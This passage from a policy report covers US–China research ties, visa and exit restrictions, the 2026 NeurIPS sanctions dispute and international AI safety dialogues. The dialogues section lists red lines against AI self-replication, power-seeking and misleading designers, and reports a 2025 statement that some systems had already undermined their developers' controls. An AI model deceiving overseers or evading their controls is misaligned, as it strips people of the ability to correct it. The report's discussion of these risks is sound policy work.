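These percentages are probably too high. The forum, which scientists had founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, distributed the survey through its members and 11 professional associations. No one knows how many people received it. People who felt threatened had more reason to respond, and they knew the survey's purpose. Xie and colleagues warn that both problems would exaggerate the harm. Respondents were also older than similar academics in census data and about twice as likely to work in engineering or computer science. The widely quoted finding that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers combines the 51 percent who felt unsafe with the 21 percent who were unsure.

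A smaller survey at five universities, with a known response rate of 32 percent, produced lower figures. It found that 28 percent had considered avoiding federal grants, compared with 34 percent of all respondents to the forum's survey, including those who had never held a federal grant. About 32 percent had thought about moving to Asia, compared with 46 percent in the forum's survey. The fear was therefore common even if the forum's survey overstated it.

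Of those who answered the question about their university's attitude, 80 percent remembered it encouraging collaboration in China before 2018, but only 3 percent said it still did. Memory may have exaggerated the contrast, but it is so large that many universities had probably changed their attitude. A scientist whose university no longer encourages collaboration might turn down a joint project even without fearing arrest.

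### Comparing groups before and after 2016

Surveys record what people say they might do. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, measured what they did. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar group that should have been less affected. Suppose the share of ethnically Chinese students choosing American doctoral programs fell from 30 to 25 percent, while the share of other students fell from 24 to 22 percent. The estimated effect would be

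(25 − 30) − (22 − 24) = −3 percentage points.

The subtraction removes changes common to both groups, such as a general decline in the appeal of American universities. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Flynn and colleagues found that the groups had moved roughly in parallel before 2016, when relations between the United States and China began to deteriorate.

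They obtained students' education and job histories from 836,495 public CVs and inferred ethnicity from names. They took citation and publication data from a large database of scientific papers. The table shows the main comparisons, which cover science, engineering and medicine.

| Outcome | Affected group | Comparison group | Estimated change after 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a US doctoral program | Ethnically Chinese students | Other students | 3.5 points lower, a 15% fall |
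| First job in the US after a US degree | Ethnically Chinese graduates | Other graduates | 3.6 points lower, a 4% fall |
| Citations by teams in China | References to US papers | References to UK papers | 1.4 points lower, about 6.5% of the usual US share |
| Citations of Chinese papers | Teams in the US | Teams in the UK | No detectable change |
| Output of researchers in China | Those who had relied on US research | Those who had relied on UK research | No detectable change |
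| Output of researchers in the US | Ethnically Chinese researchers | Similar researchers of other ethnicities | 8–11% lower, and a 10% higher rate of ceasing to publish |

Most of the students who avoided the United States still left China, and they became more likely to enroll in other English-speaking countries. The shift away from the United States was steepest among graduates of top universities. Citations of American papers by teams in China also fell more for recent, highly cited work. Chinese researchers were apparently following the newest American work less closely, though their output had not suffered by 2019, when the data end.

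The study also cannot isolate the effect of the China Initiative, because the changes started two years before the initiative did and the data stop before Gang Chen's arrest. Among ethnically Chinese researchers in America, output fell by about as much for those with no recorded connection to China as for those with one. It also fell among people with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, many of whom had probably grown up in America. Flynn and colleagues therefore attribute the changes mainly to a chilling effect. The term usually means avoiding lawful activity for fear of investigation or punishment, but they also include feeling unwelcome.

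Other causes may have contributed to the fall in output. Flynn and colleagues point out that ethnically Chinese professors may have relied more on Chinese doctoral students, whose numbers were falling. Company hiring could also matter, because a computer scientist who leaves a university for a secretive company may stop publishing without becoming less productive. If ethnically Chinese researchers were concentrated in fields where companies were hiring, some of the apparent decline could reflect their success in getting those jobs.

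### Why most top AI researchers stayed

These findings are compatible with the 87 percent retention that Sheehan and Zhuang found among leading Chinese-origin AI researchers, because a group can have high retention and still lose more people than before. In the working paper's data, about 85 percent of all graduates took their first job in America. A fall of 3.6 percentage points from that level would leave more than 80 percent staying.

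The studies also cover different people. Engineering and computer science together made up only a fifth of the 2021 moves to China that Xie and colleagues recorded, and AI is just one part of that category. Life scientists, who left in the largest numbers, usually depend more on federal grants than AI researchers at companies do. Flynn and colleagues found the largest losses among students who never arrived, and Sheehan and Zhuang's sample leaves those students out.

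The United States has still lost some prominent AI researchers. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision and learning center at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Chinese social media users circulated an article sarcastically thanking President Trump for sending researchers like him home. The article is evidence of how readers in China saw Zhu's return, but it doesn't establish why he returned.

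### Departures since 2022

More recent figures suggest senior scientists are still leaving. Researchers at Princeton and Harvard counted 668 tenured or tenure-track scientists of Chinese descent who gave up their American affiliations between 2022 and 2026 for posts in China and other countries. The count is preliminary, and Hu Xijin took it from a Wall Street Journal report. It cannot be compared with the earlier figure of 2,621 departures in a single year, which also included students, postdocs and other researchers without faculty posts.

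The New York Post listed at least 105 scientists who had left American universities or companies for China since 2024. Nearly half of those who moved in the past year worked in biotechnology and medicine. A list compiled by reporters can't show how common such moves are, especially if reporters have begun to look harder for them.

Investigations are only one possible reason for these moves. Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026) reports that foreign universities have been recruiting American scientists of all backgrounds with promises of stable funding, because the Trump administration has cut research budgets. 星島日報's *頂尖華人科學家正在加速離開美國* (2026) mentions funding cuts and Chinese scientists' worries about safety. Comparing departure rates for scientists of Chinese descent and others in the same fields would help separate the two explanations.

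The statistician Jun Liu left a tenured post at Harvard for Tsinghua University in 2025, having accepted the offer shortly before Trump won the 2024 election. He told the Wall Street Journal that he wanted to be near his mother and to build a new department, and that Tsinghua did not offer better pay. He then had to cancel joint projects with Harvard colleagues because listing him as a co-author might cause them problems. AlShebli and colleagues found that many AI scientists who moved to China kept working with Americans, but their data ended in 2021. If cases like Liu's have become common, returning scientists may now be able to work with fewer American colleagues than those data suggest.

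### Did the initiative prevent theft?

Olsen did not estimate in his speech how much theft the initiative had prevented, and the two main studies of its effects on scientists measured only harms. Convictions are a poor substitute for such an estimate because they do not measure how many thefts were deterred. A rise in convictions could mean that enforcement had improved, that theft had increased, or both.

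Disclosure would be easier to measure. Agencies could audit a random sample of grant holders before and after a wave of prosecutions, and compare the change with that at agencies with few prosecutions. The results would show whether fear of prosecution made scientists declare more of their foreign posts, though not whether it stopped anyone from stealing. Without such evidence, the case for prosecuting disclosure errors is weaker than the case for prosecuting theft. Prosecuting errors may scare some scientists out of applying for grants, which protects no secrets, and letting them correct their forms might secure the same information with less harm.

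For AI, the costs and benefits may also fall on different institutions. The studies of departures and output mostly follow people who publish, but companies hold the most valuable AI secrets and employ many of the leading Chinese-origin researchers. Flynn and colleagues cite one study of skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies, by Sim and Hong (2025), which found that tensions between the two countries led them to work harder, whereas output fell among academics. This finding doesn't show whether the employees became less willing to talk to former colleagues in China.

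## Who can still travel, meet and publish together?

Fear of investigation discourages some researchers from working with colleagues in the other country. Formal rules also stop people who would like to meet. In March 2026 the American organizers of the NeurIPS conference appeared to exclude much of China's AI industry, then reversed themselves within four days. China's limits on travel by AI specialists have lasted longer and reportedly spread to some of their families.

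### The NeurIPS dispute

On March 23, the foundation that runs NeurIPS released the handbook for its December conference. According to Caixin Global (2026), the foundation explicitly tied paper submissions to US sanctions for the first time. It said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organizations. The handbook linked to a search tool from the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), and readers concluded that every organization in the tool was barred. The Wire China, an online magazine, named Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk and major Chinese telecom firms among the companies that seemed to be affected.

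The tool combines lists that have different legal effects. Americans may do almost no business with anyone on the strictest list, the Specially Designated Nationals list. A separate list names Chinese companies that the US government links to the military or to surveillance. Americans may not invest in these companies' shares but can deal with them in other ways. The four companies above were on this investment list, which gave the foundation no legal reason to refuse their papers.

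The organizers defended the rule at first. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, an article reposted by celebsover50, quotes them as saying the rule was "about legal requirements" and that they were seeking legal advice.

On March 25 the China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers or accept reviewing roles. It reacted similarly in 2019, when the engineering society IEEE restricted reviewing by Huawei employees.

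The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's main national body for scientists and engineers, followed on March 26. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, quotes its complaint that the conference had brought "political hegemony into academic exchanges". CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend. *CAST Halts NeurIPS 2026 Funding for Chinese Scholars Over US Sanctions Clash* dates this decision to March 27, while other accounts date it to March 26. CAST also decided not to count papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 when assessing scientists' work. Some researchers outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers.

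The organizers apologized on March 27. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. It replaced the link and welcomed submissions from "all compliant institutions and individuals".

The foundation is an American nonprofit, so it still has to obey US sanctions. It is less clear how far they apply to peer review. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that in 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from countries under American embargoes. That decision concerned authors in particular countries, so it does not settle what a conference may do for an author whose employer is on the strictest list. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, suggested the organizers should at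 least have told researchers whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption.

Accounts also differ on how many Chinese organizations remain barred. The Wire China says the narrower list is aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups, while Tang writes that the Specially Designated Nationals list includes about 873 Chinese entities. The list covers many kinds of sanctions, and most of those entities probably never submit AI papers.

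### Did Chinese researchers come back?

CAST did not restore credit for NeurIPS papers after the apology. Before the May deadline, one Chinese researcher told The Wire China that he found it hard to decide whether to submit, partly because his co-authors, in different regions and companies, faced different constraints. Another, who had helped run the review process in earlier years, said many colleagues would stay away for fear of seeming "politically incorrect" and harming their careers. Chinese scientific bodies had meanwhile asked the organizers of domestic AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

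The boycott was not complete, as the organizing committee for 2026 included at least one researcher from Peking University. The conference opens in Sydney on December 6, and no count has yet been published of how many authors or visitors come from China. The author count could usefully be compared with 2025, when about 37 to 41 percent of authors worked in China. Papers and attendance would need separate counts, since someone can publish at a conference without getting permission or money to travel to it.

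PulseAugur's *China leads AI conference paper submissions amid US tensions*, an AI-written summary, reports that mainland China and Hong Kong supplied more than half of the papers accepted by the International Conference on Learning Representations, and infers that political tension has not deterred Chinese researchers much. But the authors submitted these papers months before the NeurIPS dispute began, so the figure cannot show how they responded to it.

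### China's published exit rules

Premier Li Qiang signed a regulation on leaving and entering China that Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced on July 31. It took effect on September 15. The text, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives three grounds on which authorities may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving:

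- The person has served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. The ban lasts from six months to three years.
- The person has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests. The ban again lasts from six months to three years, counted from the person's return to China.
- The person has violated rules such as those on exporting technology, in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no time limit for this ban.

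Authorities must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they can withhold this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

None of this is a general requirement that AI researchers get permission to travel. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that authorities may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. China's internet regulator also assured the public that the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activity (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026).

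The terms are still broad. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that officials could define the offenses vaguely and adjust them easily. He said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will have to see actual cases to learn how officials use the power.

The rules could also affect members of the diaspora. A Chinese citizen who works for an American AI company is still subject to them when visiting family in China, and officials could stop that person from leaving if they decided the work had illegally harmed China's security. A former Chinese citizen who has become an American enters China as a foreigner under different rules, and can be banned from entry for one to five years for making false statements on a visa application. Anyone who issues an invitation letter is responsible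 for its accuracy, so a university hosting an AI safety workshop has to describe the visit carefully.

### Reports that AI staff need approval

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, has described a separate and much wider system of travel approval. It reported on May 26, in an article carried by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), that some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official permission to travel abroad. Officials reportedly chose people by their importance to the country rather than only by seniority or employer.

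Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). The report is still plausible, because Beijing has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state companies. Some private AI engineers already had to report their trips, and in 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States.

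According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), Bloomberg reported on September 28 that the controls had reached the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives, who need approval even for short trips. This was not a total ban, and it was unclear whether the rule applied to the families of everyone under restriction. InternetUA, a Ukrainian site that also summarized the report, says officials planned to add more people to the list over time.

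The approvals probably do not rest on the September regulation alone. Song and Guan write that the regulation does not automatically extend restrictions to relatives' applications for residence or nationality abroad. They also distinguish an employer's internal approval, common in state organizations, from a formal ban that border officers enforce. If private companies now use internal approval too, an employee might be legally free to travel but risk losing a job or a government contract. Far more people could therefore stay home than the published law bars from traveling.

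### Manus and Beijing's reasons

Manus is an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore. Meta, an American company, agreed to buy it for $2 billion. While Chinese authorities investigated the sale, they barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, according to the *Financial Times*. In April 2026, Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*).

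Japan's Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC, 2026) dates the reported exit ban on Manus's chief executive to March, four months before the new regulation appeared. Chinese law already allowed exit bans, but CISTEC writes that the regulation gives a clear legal basis for using them when national security may be at risk. Bloomberg's sources said the approval system for AI staff was not necessarily a response to Manus.

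Officials gave a broader reason in what appears to be the official explanation of the regulation, published by the financial news service Zhitongcaijing (2026). They said that some people had left the country and then illegally transferred technology, while others had become involved in gambling or telephone fraud. Beijing's concern about technology resembles the American case for research security. A team that moves abroad takes its working knowledge with it, and a company cannot recover that knowledge by canceling a sale.

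The controls may also drive away some of the people they are meant to keep. Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for retaining talent. An ambitious engineer who expects to need permission later has a reason to leave before becoming important enough to go on the list.

### American limits on visas and work

American restrictions fall more heavily on people at the start of their careers. Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed on May 29, 2020, bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas. It applies to people who have studied at, worked for or received money from an organization that supports China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of using civilian technology to strengthen the armed forces. The US government never published a full list of these organizations,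 so an applicant from a Chinese technical university may not know in advance whether the rule applies. Undergraduates and permanent US residents are exempt. The proclamation has no end date, and President Biden left it in force.

On May 28, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields or with ties to the Communist Party. He also promised closer scrutiny of new applicants from China and Hong Kong. Within weeks President Trump was more welcoming, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000 Chinese students. Students choosing a doctoral program that year could not easily tell which policy would last.

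A proclamation of September 19, 2025, required a $100,000 payment for many new H-1B visas, the usual route for skilled foreign employees. It covered all nationalities and mainly affected people applying from abroad. Foreign students who moved directly from an American university to an American job were generally exempt. The requirement took effect on September 21, 2025, and was set to last 12 months unless the president extended it.

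Export law limits what Chinese employees can see once they arrive. If an American company shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in its US office, the government may treat this as an export to China and require a license. Permanent residents are exempt, and the rule generally does not cover published research. A Chinese employee and an American colleague can therefore discuss a published safety paper freely but might need a license to discuss the design of the chips that ran the experiment.

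None of these measures bans Chinese researchers as a group from visiting the United States for a conference. But visitors need visas, and officials can delay applications from people in sensitive fields. Meeting in a third country such as Australia avoids the need for an American visa, though a researcher at a Chinese company might still need Beijing's approval, and a Chinese student in Boston might worry about getting back into the United States.

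### Are researchers publishing together less?

Joint papers have grown in number, but more slowly than would be expected from the growth of AI research. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, used 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. They first calculated how many papers each pair of countries would write together if partners were chosen at random, given each country's total collaborations and number of partner countries. They then compared this expected number with the actual one, using a z-score:

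z = (actual papers − expected papers) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical amount by which the number of joint papers would vary by chance. Suppose two countries wrote 900 joint papers when 1,000 were expected, with a standard deviation of 50. The score would be −2. If they later wrote 4,500 when 5,000 were expected, with a standard deviation of 100, the score would fall to −5, even though the number of joint papers had increased fivefold.

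Gallo and colleagues found this kind of divergence between the United States and China from 2000 to 2021, and two alternative models gave similar results. But a z-score measures how hard a gap is to explain by chance, not how large it is. The shortfall in the example is 10 percent both times, so a falling score is weaker evidence of separation than it appears.

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million Web of Science publications spanning 25 years. The Wire China reports that she found the US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019 and that the share of joint publications has since declined. The share can fall even if the number of joint papers doesn't, because Chinese research has grown so quickly. In 2025, authors in China led 40 percent of the articles published by the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science publisher, double the share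 in 2020.

Both studies suggest that joint work has become less central to AI research in the US and China. The long decline in Gallo and colleagues' scores began well before the China Initiative, so recent restrictions can explain only part of it. Their data on AI papers also end before the NeurIPS dispute, the new exit rules and most of the growth in large language models. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 conference papers up to 2024, but it was designed to compare branches of AI, not to measure ties between two particular countries.

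Publication counts miss unpublished contact, and they may miss more if researchers leave colleagues' names off papers to avoid trouble. They can also overstate collaboration, because a paper by one person with posts in both countries can count as international. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who helped organize NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that he saw "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries and that people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. There are thousands of joint papers, so collaboration cannot be that rare across the whole field, but it may be among the people he knows.

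### Who loses the most contact?

| Group | Main obstacles | What often remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Chinese scientists with official support | Permission for trips; American visas | Government talks and invited expert meetings |
| Important staff at private Chinese AI companies | Reported need for travel approval, sometimes for relatives too | Meetings in China; remote contact their employers allow |
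| Chinese academics seeking promotion | Loss of CAST funding and credit for NeurIPS 2026 | Other conferences |
| Chinese graduate students and postdocs | American visa limits; fear of losing a visa | Study in other countries; some American programs |
| Chinese citizens working in America | Possible trouble at either border | Contact with visitors to the United States; remote contact |

Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expects the ability to travel to depend increasingly on rank. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li suggests that elite researchers, founders and executives may still have the connections and money to cross borders, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs move less. But Bloomberg reports that a founder's importance to China's AI industry can put them on the list of people who need approval to travel,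 so official support now probably matters more than fame or money.

Over the next few years, safety cooperation will probably suffer most from the loss of contact between mid-career company staff. They run tests and investigate failures, so they know details that a senior scientist may not. They are also less likely than senior scientists to receive an invitation that the Chinese government wants them to accept. Students lose less immediate influence, but they miss the years of shared work that usually lead to later ties. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it was now very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University.

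A scientist whom Beijing has cleared to travel may have good access to decision-makers, as Zhu Guangya did in the nuclear talks, but may be less free to criticize Chinese policy or discuss an accident the government has not disclosed. Governments can use a meeting of only approved participants to exchange messages, but it is a weaker source of independent evidence about risk.

### What remote contact can replace

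People who already know each other can write papers, compare published test results and explain a new regulation over video without meeting in person. AlShebli and colleagues found that many AI researchers who moved to China were still working with Americans a decade later. Much of that work must have happened remotely, so losing one conference should not end a long professional relationship.

New relationships are harder to start remotely. A video call has an agenda and a guest list, whereas at a conference two strangers can discover over lunch that they have the same problem with a test. Working in the same room also helps people pass on tacit knowledge and judge how carefully a colleague works. People may be reluctant to disclose an embarrassing failure on a line that a company or government could monitor.

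Export controls can still apply when researchers stay home. Song and Guan warn Chinese companies that cloud storage, remote access and even conversations could transfer controlled technology abroad. American export rules can likewise apply to a file sent by email. Remote meetings are therefore safest for public research and general explanations of risk, and least suitable for unpublished details of a company's systems.

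Holding a conference in several places helps researchers who can't travel freely take part, but it can also keep them from meeting each other. In 2026 NeurIPS is meeting in Sydney, with smaller gatherings in Atlanta and Paris. A Chinese student at an American university can present in Atlanta without risking a return trip through US immigration, but won't meet a colleague from Beijing who goes to Sydney.

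## Have these ties helped produce shared assessments of AI risk?

Some senior scientists have kept meeting even as travel and joint publication have become harder. Since October 2023, researchers from China, North America and Europe have held five International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a joint statement at each. Chinese experts have also contributed to two longer documents, the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report. A shared risk assessment needs to cover how likely the dangers are and how good the evidence is, and these texts differ in how fully they cover both. The public record shows only part of what diaspora ties contributed to them.

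### Five dialogues

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the series' own web page, the participants met at Ditchley Park on October 31, 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit began at Bletchley Park. In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a news release from Russell's research center, CHAI, Bengio and Russell demanded that developers prove their systems safe before deploying them. Yao and Zhang spoke more generally of cooperation and investment.

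Five months later in Beijing, all four signed a text that put the burden of proof on developers. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
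- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The signatories also wanted governments to register the most powerful models, and developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They recommended visiting researcher programs, which would create new cross-border ties.

The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, focused on emergency preparedness and ways to verify safety claims. The fourth, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about deception by AI systems. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organization, points out that earlier statements had described the risks as largely in the future. The Shanghai signatories warned that some existing systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' controls. They called for mandatory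 safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design.

In London in April 2026, the participants turned to misuse by criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their statement in Chinese and English. They forecast that within a year, groups or individuals with very few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. This forecast is the most testable claim in the series, but the signatories did not specify which capabilities, so people may still disagree in April 2027 about whether it came true. They also said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate the response.

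People who accept an invitation to such a meeting usually take the dangers seriously already, so their agreement is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The same is true of the public statements that Wasil and Durgin collected.

### The careers of the Beijing signatories

Of the 25 people who signed the Beijing statement, 13 worked in China. Their public biographies show where they had studied and worked before.

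| Career | Signatories working in China |
|---|---|
| Degree or job in the United States | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Zhang HongJiang, Edward Tian, Wang Zhongyuan |
| Degree from another foreign country | Fu Ying and Yang Yaodong (Britain), Li Hang (Japan) |
| Degrees only from China | Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun, Zhang Peng, Tian Tian |

Nine of the 13 had studied or worked abroad, six of them in the United States. In the Hoover Institution's data, more than half of the DeepSeek authors with known careers had never held a post outside China. But the DeepSeek authors are mostly much younger, and when Yao and Xue were students, an ambitious Chinese scientist often had to go abroad for a good doctorate. The organizers may have chosen people for their foreign contacts, or invited eminent scientists who happened to have them.

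Yao has the longest American career in the group. He grew up in Taiwan, earned doctorates in physics at Harvard and computer science at the University of Illinois, and taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and, from 1986, Princeton. He won the Turing Award in 2000 and moved to Tsinghua in 2004. He is a returnee only in a loose sense, because he had never studied or worked in mainland China before. At least one of his former colleagues, Ed Felten, attended the first dialogue and signed the 2023 statement. Felten had taught in the same Princeton department as Yao for about a decade, but there is no public evidence that Yao invited him.

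Another set of ties formed in Beijing at Microsoft Research Asia, where Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang HongJiang, Li Hang and Wang Zhongyuan had all worked. The lab gave these participants a common American employer without requiring them to emigrate. Its first director, Kai-Fu Lee, was among the executives who met the scientists on the second day, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

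Almost no signatories belonged to the diaspora in the strict sense. The only one based in the United States was Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor with a first degree from Tsinghua. Returnees were much more prominent, and both Chinese conveners had American doctorates.

The signatories Bengio, Yao and Xue also co-wrote, with others, an article about extreme AI risks that *Science* published in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting. Because the article is so recent, it could as easily have resulted from the dialogues as helped bring them about.

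### Who invited them, and who wrote the text?

FAR, an American AI safety nonprofit, organized the first meeting together with Russell's center and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR project, has run the series since. The two meetings in China had Chinese partners: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2024, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute in 2025. Yao is dean of the Qi Zhi Institute, so his role went well beyond lending his name. In their accounts, the organizers do not explain who drew up the guest lists.

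Tsinghua AIR reports that the participants wrote and signed the London statement together over three days. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that the participants in Venice spent the first half of the meeting on the text and then showed it to policy experts. Neither account identifies who wrote the first draft, what the participants disagreed about, or whether anyone refused to sign. The signatures are weaker evidence of agreement if the organizers' staff wrote a draft that the scientists barely changed than if Chinese and Western participants argued over every line.

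### The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

In April 2025, Singapore's government brought scientists together to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting Singapore Consensus covered how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release. It had 88 signatories from 11 countries, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a recent graduate's essay that was a runner-up in an annual contest.

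The second edition followed a meeting in May 2026 of more than 100 people from 13 countries. Its drafting is better documented than that of the dialogue statements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists three lead writers, one of whom works for Concordia AI. The text drew on the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas. A 14-member steering committee and the participants commented on it over several rounds. The new edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because misuse has grown despite efforts to prevent it.

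The International AI Safety Report reviews evidence on the capabilities and risks of AI systems and how developers might reduce those risks. The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for it, and Bengio chairs it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, with Yao and Zhang as senior advisers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group for both editions. China is listed among the countries that nominated members of the expert panel, but the United States is not. American expertise was still well represented, because many of the writers work at American universities. The 18 industry reviewers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but no Chinese company.

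| Document | Who decided the text | Likelihood or timing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Signatories | Possible catastrophe "within our lifetimes" | Not discussed |
| Shanghai statement, 2025 | Signatories | Some systems already undermine controls | Examples and case studies |
| London statement, 2026 | Signatories | Some state-level cyberattack capabilities spread within a year | Brief summary of studies |
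| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Lead writers, after comments | Major AI-enabled biological attack possible within months or years | Many cited studies |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Independent writing team; Bengio has final responsibility | Scenarios and forecasts to 2030 | Detailed review |

The International AI Safety Report comes closest to a full assessment of risk, but it is the hardest to describe as jointly agreed. Panel members and senior advisers comment on drafts, and the writers decide what to change. A disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any of these people or its supporting governments. Yao signed the Beijing statement, which shows that he agreed with it, but his listing as an adviser to the report shows only that he took part.

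The documents also share contributors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Bengio, Yao and Zhang had roles in all of them, and Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Ng worked on both the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report. A mistaken assumption shared by this small group could easily appear in every document.

### Joint papers on AI safety

Writing papers together could give researchers a common view of the evidence long before anyone drafts a statement. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) counted the countries of foreign co-authors on AI safety papers by American researchers. China overtook Britain as the most common partner in 2017 and kept that position through 2022, the last year with complete data. But a large majority of the American papers had no foreign co-author.

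China is also America's most common partner in AI research overall, so its lead as a partner on safety papers may reflect the size of its research community more than any special interest in safety. The figures stop before most of the growth in large language models and before the latest restrictions on travel. Two of the study's co-authors work for the Safe AI Forum, and Bengio is also a co-author, so people who run the dialogues helped produce the evidence that such cooperation is common. The count still shows that Chinese and American researchers were working together on safety years before the first dialogue.

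### China's association and its access to officials

In February 2025, during an international AI summit in Paris, several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins to a small group of Chinese experts who had become active in international discussions. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panelists welcomed the idea of a national institute after comments by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had signed the first dialogue statement. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role. The solution was a coalition that included Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai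 AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry.

In mid-2025 the association appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and it did not test models. Its main job was to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues could not establish exactly how it was connected to the government. The following month, according to Concordia AI, an official from China's economic planning agency said publicly that the institutions had set it up with government support.

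Its leading figures have good access to officials. Fu Ying, who announced the association in Paris, is a former vice foreign minister. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the expert body that published national ethical norms for AI in 2021. Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance. President Xi Jinping has written Yao a public letter of praise. In July 2025, Yao joined the Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton and two American technology executives at a meeting with Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary and a Politburo member. The official summary mentions balancing development with safety but does not record which dangers they discussed.

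This kind of access does not depend on American training. Yao and Xue earned their doctorates in the United States, but Fu's influence comes from her diplomatic career and Zeng earned his degrees in China. Singer and colleagues also suspect that the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and less because it shared the group's fear of catastrophe.

### How freely can the participants speak?

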